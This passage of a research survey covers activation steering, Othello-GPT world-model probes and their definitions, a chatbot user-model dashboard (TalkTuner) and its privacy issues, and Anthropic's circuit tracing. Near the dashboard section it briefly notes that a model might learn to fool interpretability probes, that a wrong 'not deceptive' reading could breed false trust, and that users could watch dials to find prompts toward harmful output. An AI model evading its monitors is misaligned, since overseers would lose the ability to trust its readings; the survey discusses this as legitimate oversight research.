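Other researchers have since used ITI as a baseline, with mixed results. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) tested it on the chat version of Llama 2, with a newer model, GPT-5.1, as the judge. Truthfulness rose only from 56.4% to 57.6%, but both the model and the judge were different, so this isn't a direct replication. *REAL* (2025) used multiple-choice questions, which need no judge. ITI improved accuracy on three of five Llama models and slightly reduced it on the other two. Accuracy fell much more on two Qwen2.5 models, from 40.2% to 24.5% on one and from 39.5% to 30.7% on the other.

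ITI makes the same shift for every question, which is probably a weakness. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) points out that this can spoil correct answers, so it leaves those alone and adapts the strength of the shift to each of the others. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies the direction. It sorts each head's true and false activations into clusters, pairs the clusters, and chooses the direction between a pair that best suits the current input. Across six models, this improved the combined TruthfulQA score by an average of 9.9% over the best fixed-direction method. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports a gain of about 17% over the unsteered Llama-3-8B while more than 96% of the answers stayed informative, so the loss of informativeness seen in 2023 is not inevitable.

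Researchers have also tried to predict when a steering vector will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that success correlates with properties of the activations used to make the vector. The properties it examined were how closely the difference within each pair of examples matches the overall direction, and how well the two groups of activations separate. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) pursues the same question because early optimism about steering vectors had faded.

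Side effects are harder to anticipate from the vectors themselves. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the effect that steering one behaviour had on the other. Steering one behaviour can therefore change another even when their directions look unrelated in activation space. The study did find other ways to forecast many of these effects.

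The broadest comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts and building on the earlier benchmark *AxBench* (2025). The methods included the two kinds of direction from the ITI study, differences of averages and probe weights, but applied to the whole activation at one layer instead of to selected heads. Yang and colleagues compared how strongly each method produced the intended concept with how much it harmed fluency, knowledge, reasoning and safety. Every activation-editing method that produced a concept more strongly than a well-written prompt also caused more harm. Prompting had already beaten ITI on LLaMA-7B in 2023. Yang and colleagues still see a use for steering, because a user can adjust its strength and get stronger effects than a prompt gives, if the side effects are acceptable.

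## 2024 to 2026: What a probe must show before it counts as a world model

Researchers can read and edit the whole board in Othello-GPT's activations, but the network may compute that board from a large collection of local rules. In 2024 a group of student researchers working with Nanda reported evidence of such rules. One neuron in an early layer seemed to follow the rule that if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 hold discs, then B4, C4 and D4 are "theirs". The rule is often right, because A4 may have trapped B4 and C4 against an opponent's disc on D4. It is wrong if the opponent played A4 to capture discs along row A and the discs below it are still "mine". Other parts of the network then have to outweigh the mistake. The students conjectured that Othello-GPT adds up many such rules and has no short general procedure for updating the board.

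The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell based an objection on these findings in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025). She had been unimpressed by the two-layer probes of 2022, because a powerful probe might reconstruct the board from a compressed copy of the move list. She found the linear probes impressive, and she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the result. She accepts that the network uses its representation of the board, but she also expects a world model to be abstract and easy to use. Her example is an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system that people can use to answer many questions about the planets. She thinks Othello-GPT may be closer to Ptolemy's system of epicycles, and that the network's rules could not easily be adapted to a 10-by-10 board.

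Like Othello-GPT, an ordinary program for finding legal moves uses local rules, checking one tile and one direction at a time. But the program reuses the same few lines of code everywhere, while the network seems to have separate neurons for separate parts of the board. This difference supports Mitchell's doubt about larger boards more than it counts against the network having a model of the board it was trained on. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that sophisticated mechanisms and crude heuristics coexist in the same model, so researchers should ask which of them performs a given task.

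### Rules in individual neurons

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree for every MLP neuron in the network to predict the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions. These could be whether a tile was "mine", "theirs" or empty, whether the last move was played there, or whether that move flipped its disc. In the sixth of the eight layers (layer 5 in the paper, counting from zero), the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

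They then turned each tree into a readable rule. In one example, C1 is empty, D2 is "theirs" and E3 is "mine", which makes C1 a legal move. Nanda had found a neuron for this pattern by hand in 2023. When the team replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed those neurons instead, its accuracy fell sharply, especially for neurons in the sixth and seventh layers.

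For each of the 60 playable tiles, a more specific test used two patterns, such as a diagonal and a row, that each make a move there legal. The team zeroed the neurons whose rules matched one pattern, then measured how far the move's probability fell in positions with only that pattern and in control positions with only the other.

| Tiles tested | Probability fell below | Matching pattern (% of positions) | Control pattern (% of positions) |
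|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 10% of its original value | 28.7 | 9.4 |
| All 60 | 1% of its original value | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| 48, without those near the centre | 10% of its original value | 34.4 | 7.9 |
| 48, without those near the centre | 1% of its original value | 7.7 | 0.76 |

The neurons clearly contribute to the moves their rules describe. The paper's abstract reports an effect about 5 to 10 times that in the control positions, which is on the high side, because the strictest measure gives a ratio of about 4 across all 60 tiles. The ratio reaches 10 only without the 12 tiles around the centre, which Singh and colleagues left out after seeing weaker results there. The move still kept more than a tenth of its probability in about 71% of the matching positions, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

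Most of these rules presuppose a board, because their conditions are about which discs are "mine" and "theirs". The decision trees worked about as well when the team replaced the true board with a probe's reading of it. A network can have an internal board and apply hundreds of such rules to it to find legal moves. The students' conjecture is about the earlier layers, where the network computes who owns each disc, and the trees provide less evidence about those layers.

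Singh and colleagues also checked whether the network stores a second copy of the board. They trained a linear probe that was right 99.4% of the time, removed the directions it used from the activations, and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was right only 33% of the time, which they describe as chance. However, a probe that always predicted "empty" should be right almost half the time. One possible explanation is that the score gives the three labels equal weight. A linear probe would also miss a second copy stored nonlinearly.

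### A test based on behaviour

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test that does not use the model's activations. The test applies to worlds with a finite number of states, in which each token leads from one state to another. In Othello, the states are board positions and the tokens are moves. A model has recovered such a world if, after any valid sequence, it allows exactly the continuations that the rules allow.

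Checking only the next token can be misleading. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, and they may choose any column that isn't full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 doesn't track the board, but its predictions are legal in more than 99% of states. A researcher would see it predict an illegal move only by continuing the game until a column is full.

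Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every token a probability above a threshold, 0.01 in the main experiments. In their compression test, the model should accept the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. In Othello, for example, the openings "C5, C6, D6" and "D6, C6, C5" produce the same board with White to move.

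Their distinction test uses sequences $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to different states. Let $B$ be the set of shortest continuations that are valid after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$, and let $L^m(s)$ be the continuations that the model accepts after $s$. The recall is

$$\frac{|B\cap(L^m(s_1)\setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|B|},$$

the share of real differences that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's behaviour that are real.

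They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Almost every predicted turn was legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection at least 91% of the time. The new tests gave very different results. The table also includes the two Othello networks from 2022.

| Network and training data | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
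|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also took the network trained on random routes and drew the street map implied by the routes it generated. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the strange streets.

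The failures also had practical effects. The network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of trips when the researchers left its turns unchanged, 69% when they replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and 8% when they replaced 10%. The network trained on random routes still completed 97% of trips when they replaced half its turns.

Some of the low scores may come from the training data. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, yet the distinction test would count this as a failure to recognize a legal move. This objection applies less to the compression test, because the shortest remaining route depends only on the car's location and destination. But the compression test is very strict. If a single continuation is acceptable after one sequence and not after the other, the pair scores zero. This could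 happen because a move has a probability of 0.011 after one sequence and 0.009 after the other. Such cases may be common in championship Othello, where many legal moves are bad and therefore improbable. Vafa and colleagues did try other thresholds and other ways of deciding what a model accepts.

The synthetic Othello network's score of 0.98 is more impressive because the test is so strict. That network also completed nearly perfect games after forced detours, while the championship network failed immediately. The 2022 study had already found far more illegal predictions from the championship network, and its probes had recovered the board state much more accurately from the synthetic one, although Vafa and colleagues say that earlier measures had shown the two performing similarly.

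### A definition based on internals

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, disagree with Vafa and colleagues about what a definition should cover. They argue that perfect behaviour does not prove that a system has a world model. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of all possible move sequences, but calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful. They think debates about world models are really about how systems work, often because people want to know whether good performance will carry over to unfamiliar inputs.

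They describe a network as a function $f$ from inputs $X$ to outputs $Y$. The inputs come from a world $W$ through an observation function $\alpha$. For Othello-GPT, $W$ is the game in progress and $\alpha$ maps the game to its sequence of moves. They then split the network at some layer, so that $f_1$ computes the activations $Z$ from the input and $f_2$ computes the output from $Z$. The whole network is then $f=f_2\circ f_1$, with $f_1$ applied first.

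A world model $M$ is a simplified description of the world that a simple function $g$ can read from the activations:

$$\varphi_1=g\circ f_1\circ\alpha.$$

The function $\varphi_1$ goes directly from the world to the description, as when a person looks at an Othello board and names the contents of each tile. Probing the network must give the same answer as looking at the board. Researchers also have to decide in advance what counts as simple. They might allow only linear functions for $g$ and only descriptions people can understand for $\varphi_1$. Without these limits, $g$ could compute the description itself, and almost any network would count as containing a model of anything its input determines.

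Even with these limits, many uninteresting cases would satisfy the equation, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define further terms. In the table, $h$ and $\varphi_2$ are functions a researcher would look for.

| Term | Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | no equally simple $h$ with $h=g\circ f_1$ | The description is not as easy to read from the input |
| Emergent | no equally simple $h$ with $h\circ f_2=g$ | The description is not as easy to read from the output |
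| Causally complete | some $\varphi_2$ with $\varphi_2\circ g=f_2$ | The description determines the whole output |
| Causal | some $\varphi_2$ with $\varphi_2\circ g=h\circ f_2$ | The description determines one aspect of the output, which $h$ extracts |
| Local | the equations hold for a subset $W'$ of $W$ | The model works only in some situations |

They illustrate the difference between a causal model and a causally complete one with a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed that neuron at 0 and positive text when they fixed it at 1. The neuron is a causal model of the reviewer's mood, but it is not causally complete, because mood doesn't determine the next character.

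The equation for a causal model can hold by coincidence on ordinary inputs. Suppose the activations contain two copies of the board and the later layers use only one. A probe that reads the unused copy would satisfy the equation in every real game. If a researcher edited only that copy, the equation would fail, because the predicted moves would stay the same. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore recommend testing the equation on activations that no ordinary input produces.

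### When the data already contain the model

The requirement that a world model be learned is easy to overlook. Suppose a data set records how often city names appear near the words "snow" and "palm", with counts of (9, 1) for Oslo, (2, 3) for Rome and (0, 7) for Cairo. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 8, −1 and −7, which puts the cities in order from north to south without using a network.

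Real word counts behave similarly. Word vectors became famous for solving analogies with simple arithmetic, such as matching countries with their capitals. But when the inventors of GloVe, a method for producing such vectors, made linear projections of the raw co-occurrence counts for comparison, the results were remarkably close to those of their final model. If a network receives these counts as input, a linear probe that finds geography in its activations may only have found what was already in the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore think more work is needed before anyone concludes that language models have learned the geographical information that Gurnee and Tegmark found in them in 2023. But a language model receives tokens rather than a table of counts, so applying the condition to it requires deciding what its input data are.

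Partial observations can also reveal the full state of a system. A single frame from a film of a pendulum shows its position but not its speed, while two neighbouring frames reveal both. The mathematician Floris Takens proved that $2n+1$ successive measurements of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct a system with $n$ variables. A network that receives such a series may therefore represent the whole system after doing little computation of its own.

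Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a way to measure how much a network adds. He compares a probe's score $R_H$ with a floor $\rho_O$, the best score that ordinary classifiers reach from a restricted summary of the input, and a ceiling $\rho_I$, the best score possible from the full input. The share of the remaining room, or headroom, that the probe recovers is

$$U_H=\frac{R_H-\rho_O}{\rho_I-\rho_O}.$$

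In most of Garg's examples these scores are the share of variance explained, but for Othello they are accuracies. The ceiling is 1 because the list of moves determines the board. For the floor, he records who placed each disc and how long ago, but does not calculate flips. After "E3, D3", this no-flip board still shows a white disc on E4 and a black one on D4, so two of its six discs are the wrong colour.

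Garg tested the published Othello-GPT network on 1,000 new random games, using eight positions from each.

| Labels | Floor without flips | Probe | Probe accuracy | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 0.80 | Linear | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Black, white or empty | 0.80 | Linear or two-layer, whichever did better | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | Linear | 0.99 | 0.92 |

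Before rounding, the last probe's accuracy was 0.986, so the formula gives about $(0.986-0.81)/(1-0.81)\approx0.93$, or 0.92 with Garg's unrounded floor. The linear probe for black and white, at 74% accuracy, did worse than the no-flip board, so its result was no evidence that the network computes captures. With the relative labels, the probe recovered nearly all the information that flips add.

This comparison helps fill a gap in the 2023 study, which lacked a convincing untrained baseline for the relative labels. The probes had fewer training examples than in the original studies, so the shares may be too low. The floor may also be too low, which would make the shares too high, because Garg's summary for a tile covers that tile's own history and its distance from the last move but not who owns the neighbouring discs. A disc among several opposing ones may be more likely to have changed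 colour. Garg acknowledges that a floor with rough rules for flips would be higher. A useful test would measure how much of the headroom remained above a floor built from local rules like those the students described.

Garg also calculated floors for probes from other studies. He could predict locations around the world from the spelling of place names alone, with an $R^2$ of 0.61. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes reached 0.88 and 0.91 on two Llama 2 models, so they detected information that spelling does not provide. For places in New York City, the floor was 0.33 and the probes reached only 0.22 and 0.36. The worldwide result doesn't resolve the concern about co-occurrence, because Garg's floor accounts for the letters in a name but not the words that appear near it in text.

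Classifiers that used only the wording of a conversation identified the user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status with 92% to 98% accuracy, about the same as the published probes. The conversations were role-played to reveal those attributes, so the probes' accuracy cannot show whether the model represents them internally. The evidence is stronger for probes that classify statements as true or false. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that probes trained on statements comparing numbers correctly classified 97% of statements translating Spanish into English. Garg trained a classifier on the wording of the same number statements, and it performed at chance on the translations.

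### The conditions applied to Othello-GPT

The case for a world model is strongest for the network trained on synthetic games, with the relative labels as $M$ and a linear probe as $g$.

| Condition | Question for Othello-GPT | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Can a linear probe read the board? | Tested: 99.6% of tiles correct |
| Learned | Is the board as easy to read from the moves played? | Largely tested: 92% of the headroom above a no-flip board |
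| Emergent | Is it as easy to read from the predicted moves? | Indirect evidence against |
| Causal | Do edits to the board change the predicted moves correctly? | Tested: average errors fall from 2.72 to 0.10 |
| Causally complete | Does the board alone determine the output? | Indirect and mixed evidence |
| Local | Does the model fail in some situations? | Partly tested |

Late in a game, the set of legal moves does not contain enough information to determine the colour of every disc, which suggests that the board is emergent. However, Othello-GPT's scores for legal moves differ slightly, and these differences might carry more information. Researchers could check by training a linear probe on the 60 output scores and comparing it with the usual probe. The main Othello studies do not seem to include this test.

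The evidence that the board is causal is the strongest of all. Here $\varphi_2$ is the rulebook, which maps a board to its legal moves, and $h$ picks the network's most probable moves. The 2022 experiments included boards that no legal game can reach, so they tested the equation on activations outside the ordinary range. The relative labels also make the board description sufficient for the rulebook, since with black and white labels it would also have to include whose turn it is.

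The experiments do not fit the definition exactly, though. The definition splits the network at one layer, where $Z$ includes the activations for every move so far, but researchers edited only the last move's activation and repeated the edit at several layers. In an appendix, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat this as a group of interventions, each at its own split. They compare a transformer's activations to scratch paper on which many layers read and write, and they note that editing a single layer had some effect. The interpretation is reasonable, but editing all the activations at one layer would be a more direct test, and they suggest that someone may yet invent a method for it.

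If the board is causally complete, meaning that it alone determines the output, two openings that lead to the same board must produce the same predictions. The synthetic network's compression score of 0.98 in Vafa and colleagues' results suggests that this is nearly true for which moves are acceptable, though the test does not compare exact probabilities. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg had found that legal predictions sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the full board does, especially late in the game. In those cases, the network seems to have a way of choosing moves without using the complete board.

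Li, Viégas and Wattenberg concede that Othello-GPT "uses a variety of brittle heuristics in its predictions" despite its internal world model. They allow approximations because real networks rarely satisfy any equation exactly, and they regard an approximate fit as evidence of a world model that explains only part of a network's behaviour. But they set no threshold for a good approximation, so two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a network has a world model. The definition is more useful as a list of experiments than as a way to settle such a dispute.

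Passed turns are one case where the model may be weaker. When a player has no legal move, the other player moves again, but the list of moves doesn't record the pass. Garg found that Othello-GPT's top prediction was legal in 99.94% of all positions but in 98.67% of those after a pass. The error rate after a pass is still low, but more than 20 times the overall rate. A probe tested only on these positions could show whether the network loses track of the board or whose turn it is.

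### One network with several sets of rules

Othello-GPT learned only one game. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks of the same size on pairs of games to find out whether each game would get a separate board representation. They used ordinary Othello and three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, when a move traps three or more discs in a line, only the two at the ends of the line change colour.
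- In DelFlank, players remove trapped discs from the board and may play next to any disc of their own colour. The starting position is also different.
- Iago has the same rules as Othello but assigns the tokens to different tiles.

Each network that learned two games was trained on 20 million sequences from each game and predicted moves almost perfectly in both. Linear probes could decode the board state for every game. To compare the games, the team measured the cosine similarity between the probes' directions, such as the direction for "C3 is mine" in Othello and in NoMidFlip. The similarity was about 0.95 for Othello and NoMidFlip in the early and late layers, and about 0.67 for Othello and DelFlank.

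For Othello and Iago, the similarity was 0.03, no better than chance. After the team rotated one set of directions to fit the other as well as possible, it rose to 0.98. A rotation in 512 dimensions can make even random directions look similar, so they also tested random directions, which reached 0.68. They then fitted one rotation to the activations from all layers. When they applied it at almost any layer while the network processed an Othello game, the network predicted the right moves for the corresponding Iago game. The arrangement of the board in activation space therefore does not depend on which token stands for which tile. This is a modest form of the abstraction Mitchell asks for, but it doesn't show that the network could adapt to a board it had never trained on.

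The team also edited the board in one game with directions from another game's probe. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the matching probe, and Chawla and colleagues conclude that the games share a representation. This evidence is weaker than it seems for DelFlank, because a direction with a similarity of 0.67 to the correct one still pushes the activation a long way in the correct direction, and the team applied a strong push at all eight layers. The edits show that the representations overlap enough to be interchangeable for editing the board, but not that they are identical.

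A shared representation creates a problem when the games disagree. The same moves can be legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but produce different boards. The best prediction for the next move $x$ after such a sequence $s$ is a mixture:

$$P(x\mid s)=P(g_1\mid s)\frac{\mathbb{1}[x\in V_1]}{|V_1|}+P(g_2\mid s)\frac{\mathbb{1}[x\in V_2]}{|V_2|}.$$

Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the games, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are their sets of legal moves, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the move is legal and 0 otherwise. Suppose both games are equally likely, with 8 legal moves in one and 10 in the other. A move that is legal only in the first game should get a probability of $0.5/8\approx0.06$, and one that is legal in both should get about $0.06+0.05=0.11$. To predict this, the network needs information about both boards.

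Chawla and colleagues found that the network represents most of the board the same way for both games, and that its representations of a tile differ in proportion to how often the games disagree about it. By the last layer, the probability of disagreement explained 95% of the variation in how far apart the two games' directions were. The MLP in layer 4 writes information about which game is being played, mainly on the tiles where the boards differ. One attention head in layer 5 passes this information to that layer's MLP.

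To test this path, the team used sequences that were still legal in both games and looked at the moves legal in only one. The moves legal only in Othello normally received 48% of the probability assigned to these moves. When the team pushed the activations along the path toward Othello, the share rose to 68%, and when they pushed toward NoMidFlip, it fell to 1%. The same procedure with another attention head in layer 5 had no effect. Removing the path raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.0001 to 0.0115. It hardly changed the network's overall accuracy, because the path matters only in rare positions, so an average score would not have shown its importance.

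Othello and DelFlank gave a different result. DelFlank allows so many sequences that few are also legal in Othello. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, the team expected about 19,500 to still be legal in both games at move 5 and about 19 at move 10. On longer sequences that were legal in both, the layer-5 probe read the Othello board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. It read the DelFlank board well in typical DelFlank games. By the 2025 definition, this network has a local model of DelFlank, one that becomes unreliable in situations that were very rare in training.

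The network appears to select Othello over DelFlank in its early layers. Pushing the activations toward DelFlank at layer 5 had almost no effect on the predicted moves, while a push at layer 2 or 3 made DelFlank moves much more likely. The push at layer 2 also raised the accuracy of the DelFlank probe at layer 5 from 67.1% to 77.4%, so part of the missing board was recoverable. Chawla and colleagues tested only pairs of games in equal proportions and one size of network. A language model has to handle many more sets of rules, most of them unwritten.

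## 2023 to 2026: Displays of model internals for users and for circuit researchers

The world that a chatbot might model includes its user. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) proposed a dashboard that would show users how a chatbot represents them and itself. Two years later, the AI company Anthropic published an interface for researchers tracing how a language model arrives at a particular word. Both displays label numbers inside a network in human terms, but their makers tested them in very different ways.

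### The User Model and the System Model

Viégas and Wattenberg thought that chatbots needed instruments like a car's fuel gauge or an oven's thermometer. Their closest existing example was the touchscreen in a Tesla, which draws the lanes and vehicles the car has detected. Tesla's engineers built that model of the road on purpose, but Viégas and Wattenberg conjectured that neural networks form comparable models during training, citing Othello-GPT as part of the evidence.

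They called a network's model of the person it is talking to the User Model. According to Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, the idea came from a conversation in 2023. Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man, but when she suggested a dress, it agreed and switched to feminine forms. The essay concedes that this proves little about the network's internals, since any program with statistics from enough text, even a huge table of word sequences, might make the same switch. The guess that an internal "gender" feature had changed its value depended on the world-model hypothesis.

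A User Model could also include judgments about the user. In a widely reported exchange, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told someone, "You have not been a good user." A warning that the chatbot had formed that kind of judgment might have been more useful than a display of the person's age.

The System Model covers any internal feature related to the chatbot's overall behaviour, such as whether it is producing fiction or fact, or whether it is being deceptive. Viégas and Wattenberg avoided the term "self-model" because it suggests consciousness. They advised against cartoon faces, which would imply more than the data justify, and preferred plain dials and lights. They also recommended making sudden changes stand out, a point they credit to Chris Olah and Chris Hamblin.

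They did not think a dashboard should show everything it could. For example, a programming assistant might estimate its user's skill accurately, but some users would find the estimate insulting. To decide what to show, they suggested three questions from an old saying about speech: is it true, is it necessary, and is it kind?

Viégas and Wattenberg called the argument tentative and untested. They had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of either model in a large system.

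### Reading and changing a chatbot's user model

A year later, their Harvard lab had a working prototype called TalkTuner. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, describe how they built it on an open Llama 2 chat model. Two of the team, Kenneth Li and Oam Patel, had also worked on Inference-Time Intervention, the method for steering a model toward true answers. The prototype covers only the User Model. It shows four attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. (Weaver and a notice from the Berkman Klein Center's *Inside the Black Box* (2026) both list race as well, but the study did not probe it.)

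To train probes, the team needed conversations with users whose attributes were known, so they had language models write them while playing people with assigned attributes. They then trained two sets of linear probes. For the set that supplies the readings, they added an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and took the activation at the end of that sentence. For the set that supplies the controls, they used the activation at the end of the user's message, just before the chatbot replies.

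The dashboard sits to the left of the conversation and displays a confidence level for each category, such as "child", "adolescent", "adult" and "older adult". The readings change as the user types. A user who disagrees with a reading can set the attribute by hand. The program then adds the control probe's direction for the chosen category to the activations at several layers while the model writes its reply.

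The probes were very accurate on the role-played conversations, but Garg's classifiers did about as well using only the wording. A display based on wording alone could therefore have looked much the same. This makes the controls more important as evidence, because a text classifier can't change what the chatbot does.

To test the controls, Chen and colleagues asked the chatbot questions whose answers might reasonably depend on a user attribute, then generated replies with the user model pushed toward different values. They had a second language model check whether the replies differed as expected, and the replies usually did. The control probes steered the chatbot better than the reading probes but did not classify users better. Inference-Time Intervention had similarly shown that the best direction for reading was not the best one for steering. Wattenberg told Weaver that the same system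 could give "diametrically opposed answers" depending on its model of the user.

This is good evidence that the directions affect the chatbot's answers, but weaker evidence that their labels are right. A direction that separates upper-class from lower-class role-play might also separate formal from casual writing, or long questions from short ones. Moving along it would then change the reply for several reasons. The same problem had made TCAV's results about coloured bars misleading. In Othello-GPT, changing a disc has an exact set of correct consequences, but nobody can say exactly how an answer about holiday plans should change when the user becomes richer.

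Under the definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg published in 2025, the user model can reasonably be called causal, but Garg's result weakens the case for calling it learned.

### Nineteen people try the dashboard

Chen and colleagues then gave the system to 19 people. Everyone used three versions in the same order: an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot with the readings displayed, and one with both readings and controls. The participants asked for everyday advice and talked about what they noticed.

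Participants generally liked seeing the internal readings, and the team reports that the dashboard helped them expose biased behaviour and gave them a greater sense of control. Seven explicitly said that it made the system more transparent. The readings became more accurate as a conversation went on, presumably because each message added evidence. Some participants found this fascinating and others felt watched. One described "an uncomfortable element" in an AI analysing the person behind the screen. Another preferred to see and adjust the user model, since it would exist anyway.

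The most valuable of these findings is that participants discovered bias, because it does not depend only on how they felt. They could change one attribute, repeat a question and compare the replies. The What-If Tool had let users run the same kind of experiment by editing a person's record, but here they change an internal representation and keep the question the same.

The evidence about transparency is more limited. Nineteen people are enough to reveal problems with a design but not to estimate how often ordinary users would have them. Because everyone saw the versions in the same order, practice and novelty could have influenced their opinions of the last one. A useful control would be a dashboard with plausible but invented readings. If people found that version equally transparent, their opinions would be little evidence that they had learned anything true about the chatbot. The study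 also didn't measure whether the dashboard led people to better decisions, such as rejecting bad advice.

### Wrong readings and private ones

A probe can be accurate in a test and still mislead users if the test had a different mix of people. Suppose a probe recognizes 95% of children and mistakes only 5% of adults for children. If 2% of a chatbot's users are children, the share of "child" readings that are correct is

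$$\frac{0.95\times0.02}{0.95\times0.02+0.05\times0.98}\approx0.28.$$

Nearly three-quarters of the people it labels as children would be adults. A confidence level on the screen would not correct this unless the designers had calibrated it on real users.

Role-played conversations make the problem worse, because a language model asked to imitate an older person will probably use clichés about older people. According to Weaver, mentioning a transistor radio might make the dashboard display "older adult", and even "Hi, how are you?" might change the age reading. At a 2025 workshop on the project, participants objected that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and that interfaces can hide complexity instead of explaining it. They recommended testing with real conversations.

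Viégas and Wattenberg had anticipated part of this criticism in 2023. They gave the example of a Tesla waiting at a traffic light, whose screen sometimes shows other cars jumping between lanes. They regard the flicker as useful because it reminds the driver that the car's model of the road is imperfect. Similarly, a chatbot's user could learn that the system is unsure whether the user is an adult or a child, and clear up the confusion.

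The analogy works well for the User Model, because a user can check a reading of her age against what she knows, just as a driver can look through the windscreen. But no one can easily check a reading from the System Model, such as "not deceptive". If that reading is wrong, it could create unwarranted trust rather than correct it. The defence of showing imperfect models is therefore weakest for the System Model, which is the part of the dashboard that matters most for safety.

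Privacy is a separate problem, because an accurate reading can do more harm than a wrong one. Viégas asked what happens to privacy if a chatbot guesses its user's demographics during an ordinary conversation. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain imagined a car dealer's chatbot that works out how much a customer is ready to spend. The lab answers that the model makes these inferences whether or not anyone displays them, so users are better off if they can see and correct them. That is a persuasive argument for showing users the readings, but extracting an attribute also turns a diffuse pattern of activations into a labelled record, which a company could store or sell. The 2023 essay recommended that providers let other developers request such internal data. A rule about who may keep the readings would matter as much as the user's right to see them.

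The essay also discusses two possible adversaries. A malicious user might watch the dials to find out which prompts bring a chatbot closer to harmful behaviour. Viégas and Wattenberg compare the dials to a speedometer, which tempts some people to drive fast but is still worth having. The model itself might also learn to fool the probes. Viégas and Wattenberg point out that people would have information about the model's state that the model could not easily use, and they suggest a social norm against telling a robot its own emotions. Such a norm would be hard to maintain if transcripts and readings ended up in later training data.

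In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) gave more attention to control and regulation. They compared AI instruments to speedometers, without which speed limits would make no sense, and hoped that widespread use of such instruments would help society decide where to set limits on AI. They cited their lab's prototype as evidence that the idea is feasible, along with steering research and displays by the company Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce. In February 2026, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, the internet-research centre that hosted the workshop, presented the dashboard as a prompt for debate on whether to require more transparency from AI developers.

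### Turning a computation into a graph

A dashboard shows the value of an attribute but not how the model arrived at it. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to show the steps between a prompt and the next token. They studied a small 18-layer transformer and a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They needed better units than neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated concepts. Instead of a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds an activation, the Anthropic team used a transcoder, which learns features that predict an MLP's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, a feature that reads the activation at one layer can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

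$$\hat y^{(l)}=\sum_{l'=1}^{l}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{l'\to l}\,a^{(l')}.$$

Here $a^{(l')}$ contains the feature activations of layer $l'$, most of which are zero, and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{l'\to l}$ converts them into a contribution to layer $l$.

Replacing all the MLPs with these predictions produces what the team calls a replacement model. For the 18-layer transformer, the largest version chose the same next token as the original in 50% of the test cases. To exclude easy cases, the team tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Because the replacement model can't explain the original by itself when they disagree this often, the team corrects it for each prompt they study. They add back whatever the transcoder missed and hold the attention weights at the values the original used. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on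 that prompt, though it may not use the same mechanism.

An attribution graph is a map of this corrected version for one prompt. It has four kinds of node:

| Node | What it represents | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Token | A token in the prompt | Outgoing only |
| Feature | A transcoder feature active at one position | Incoming and outgoing |
| Error | Part of an MLP's output that the transcoder missed | Outgoing only |
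| Output | A possible next token | Incoming only |

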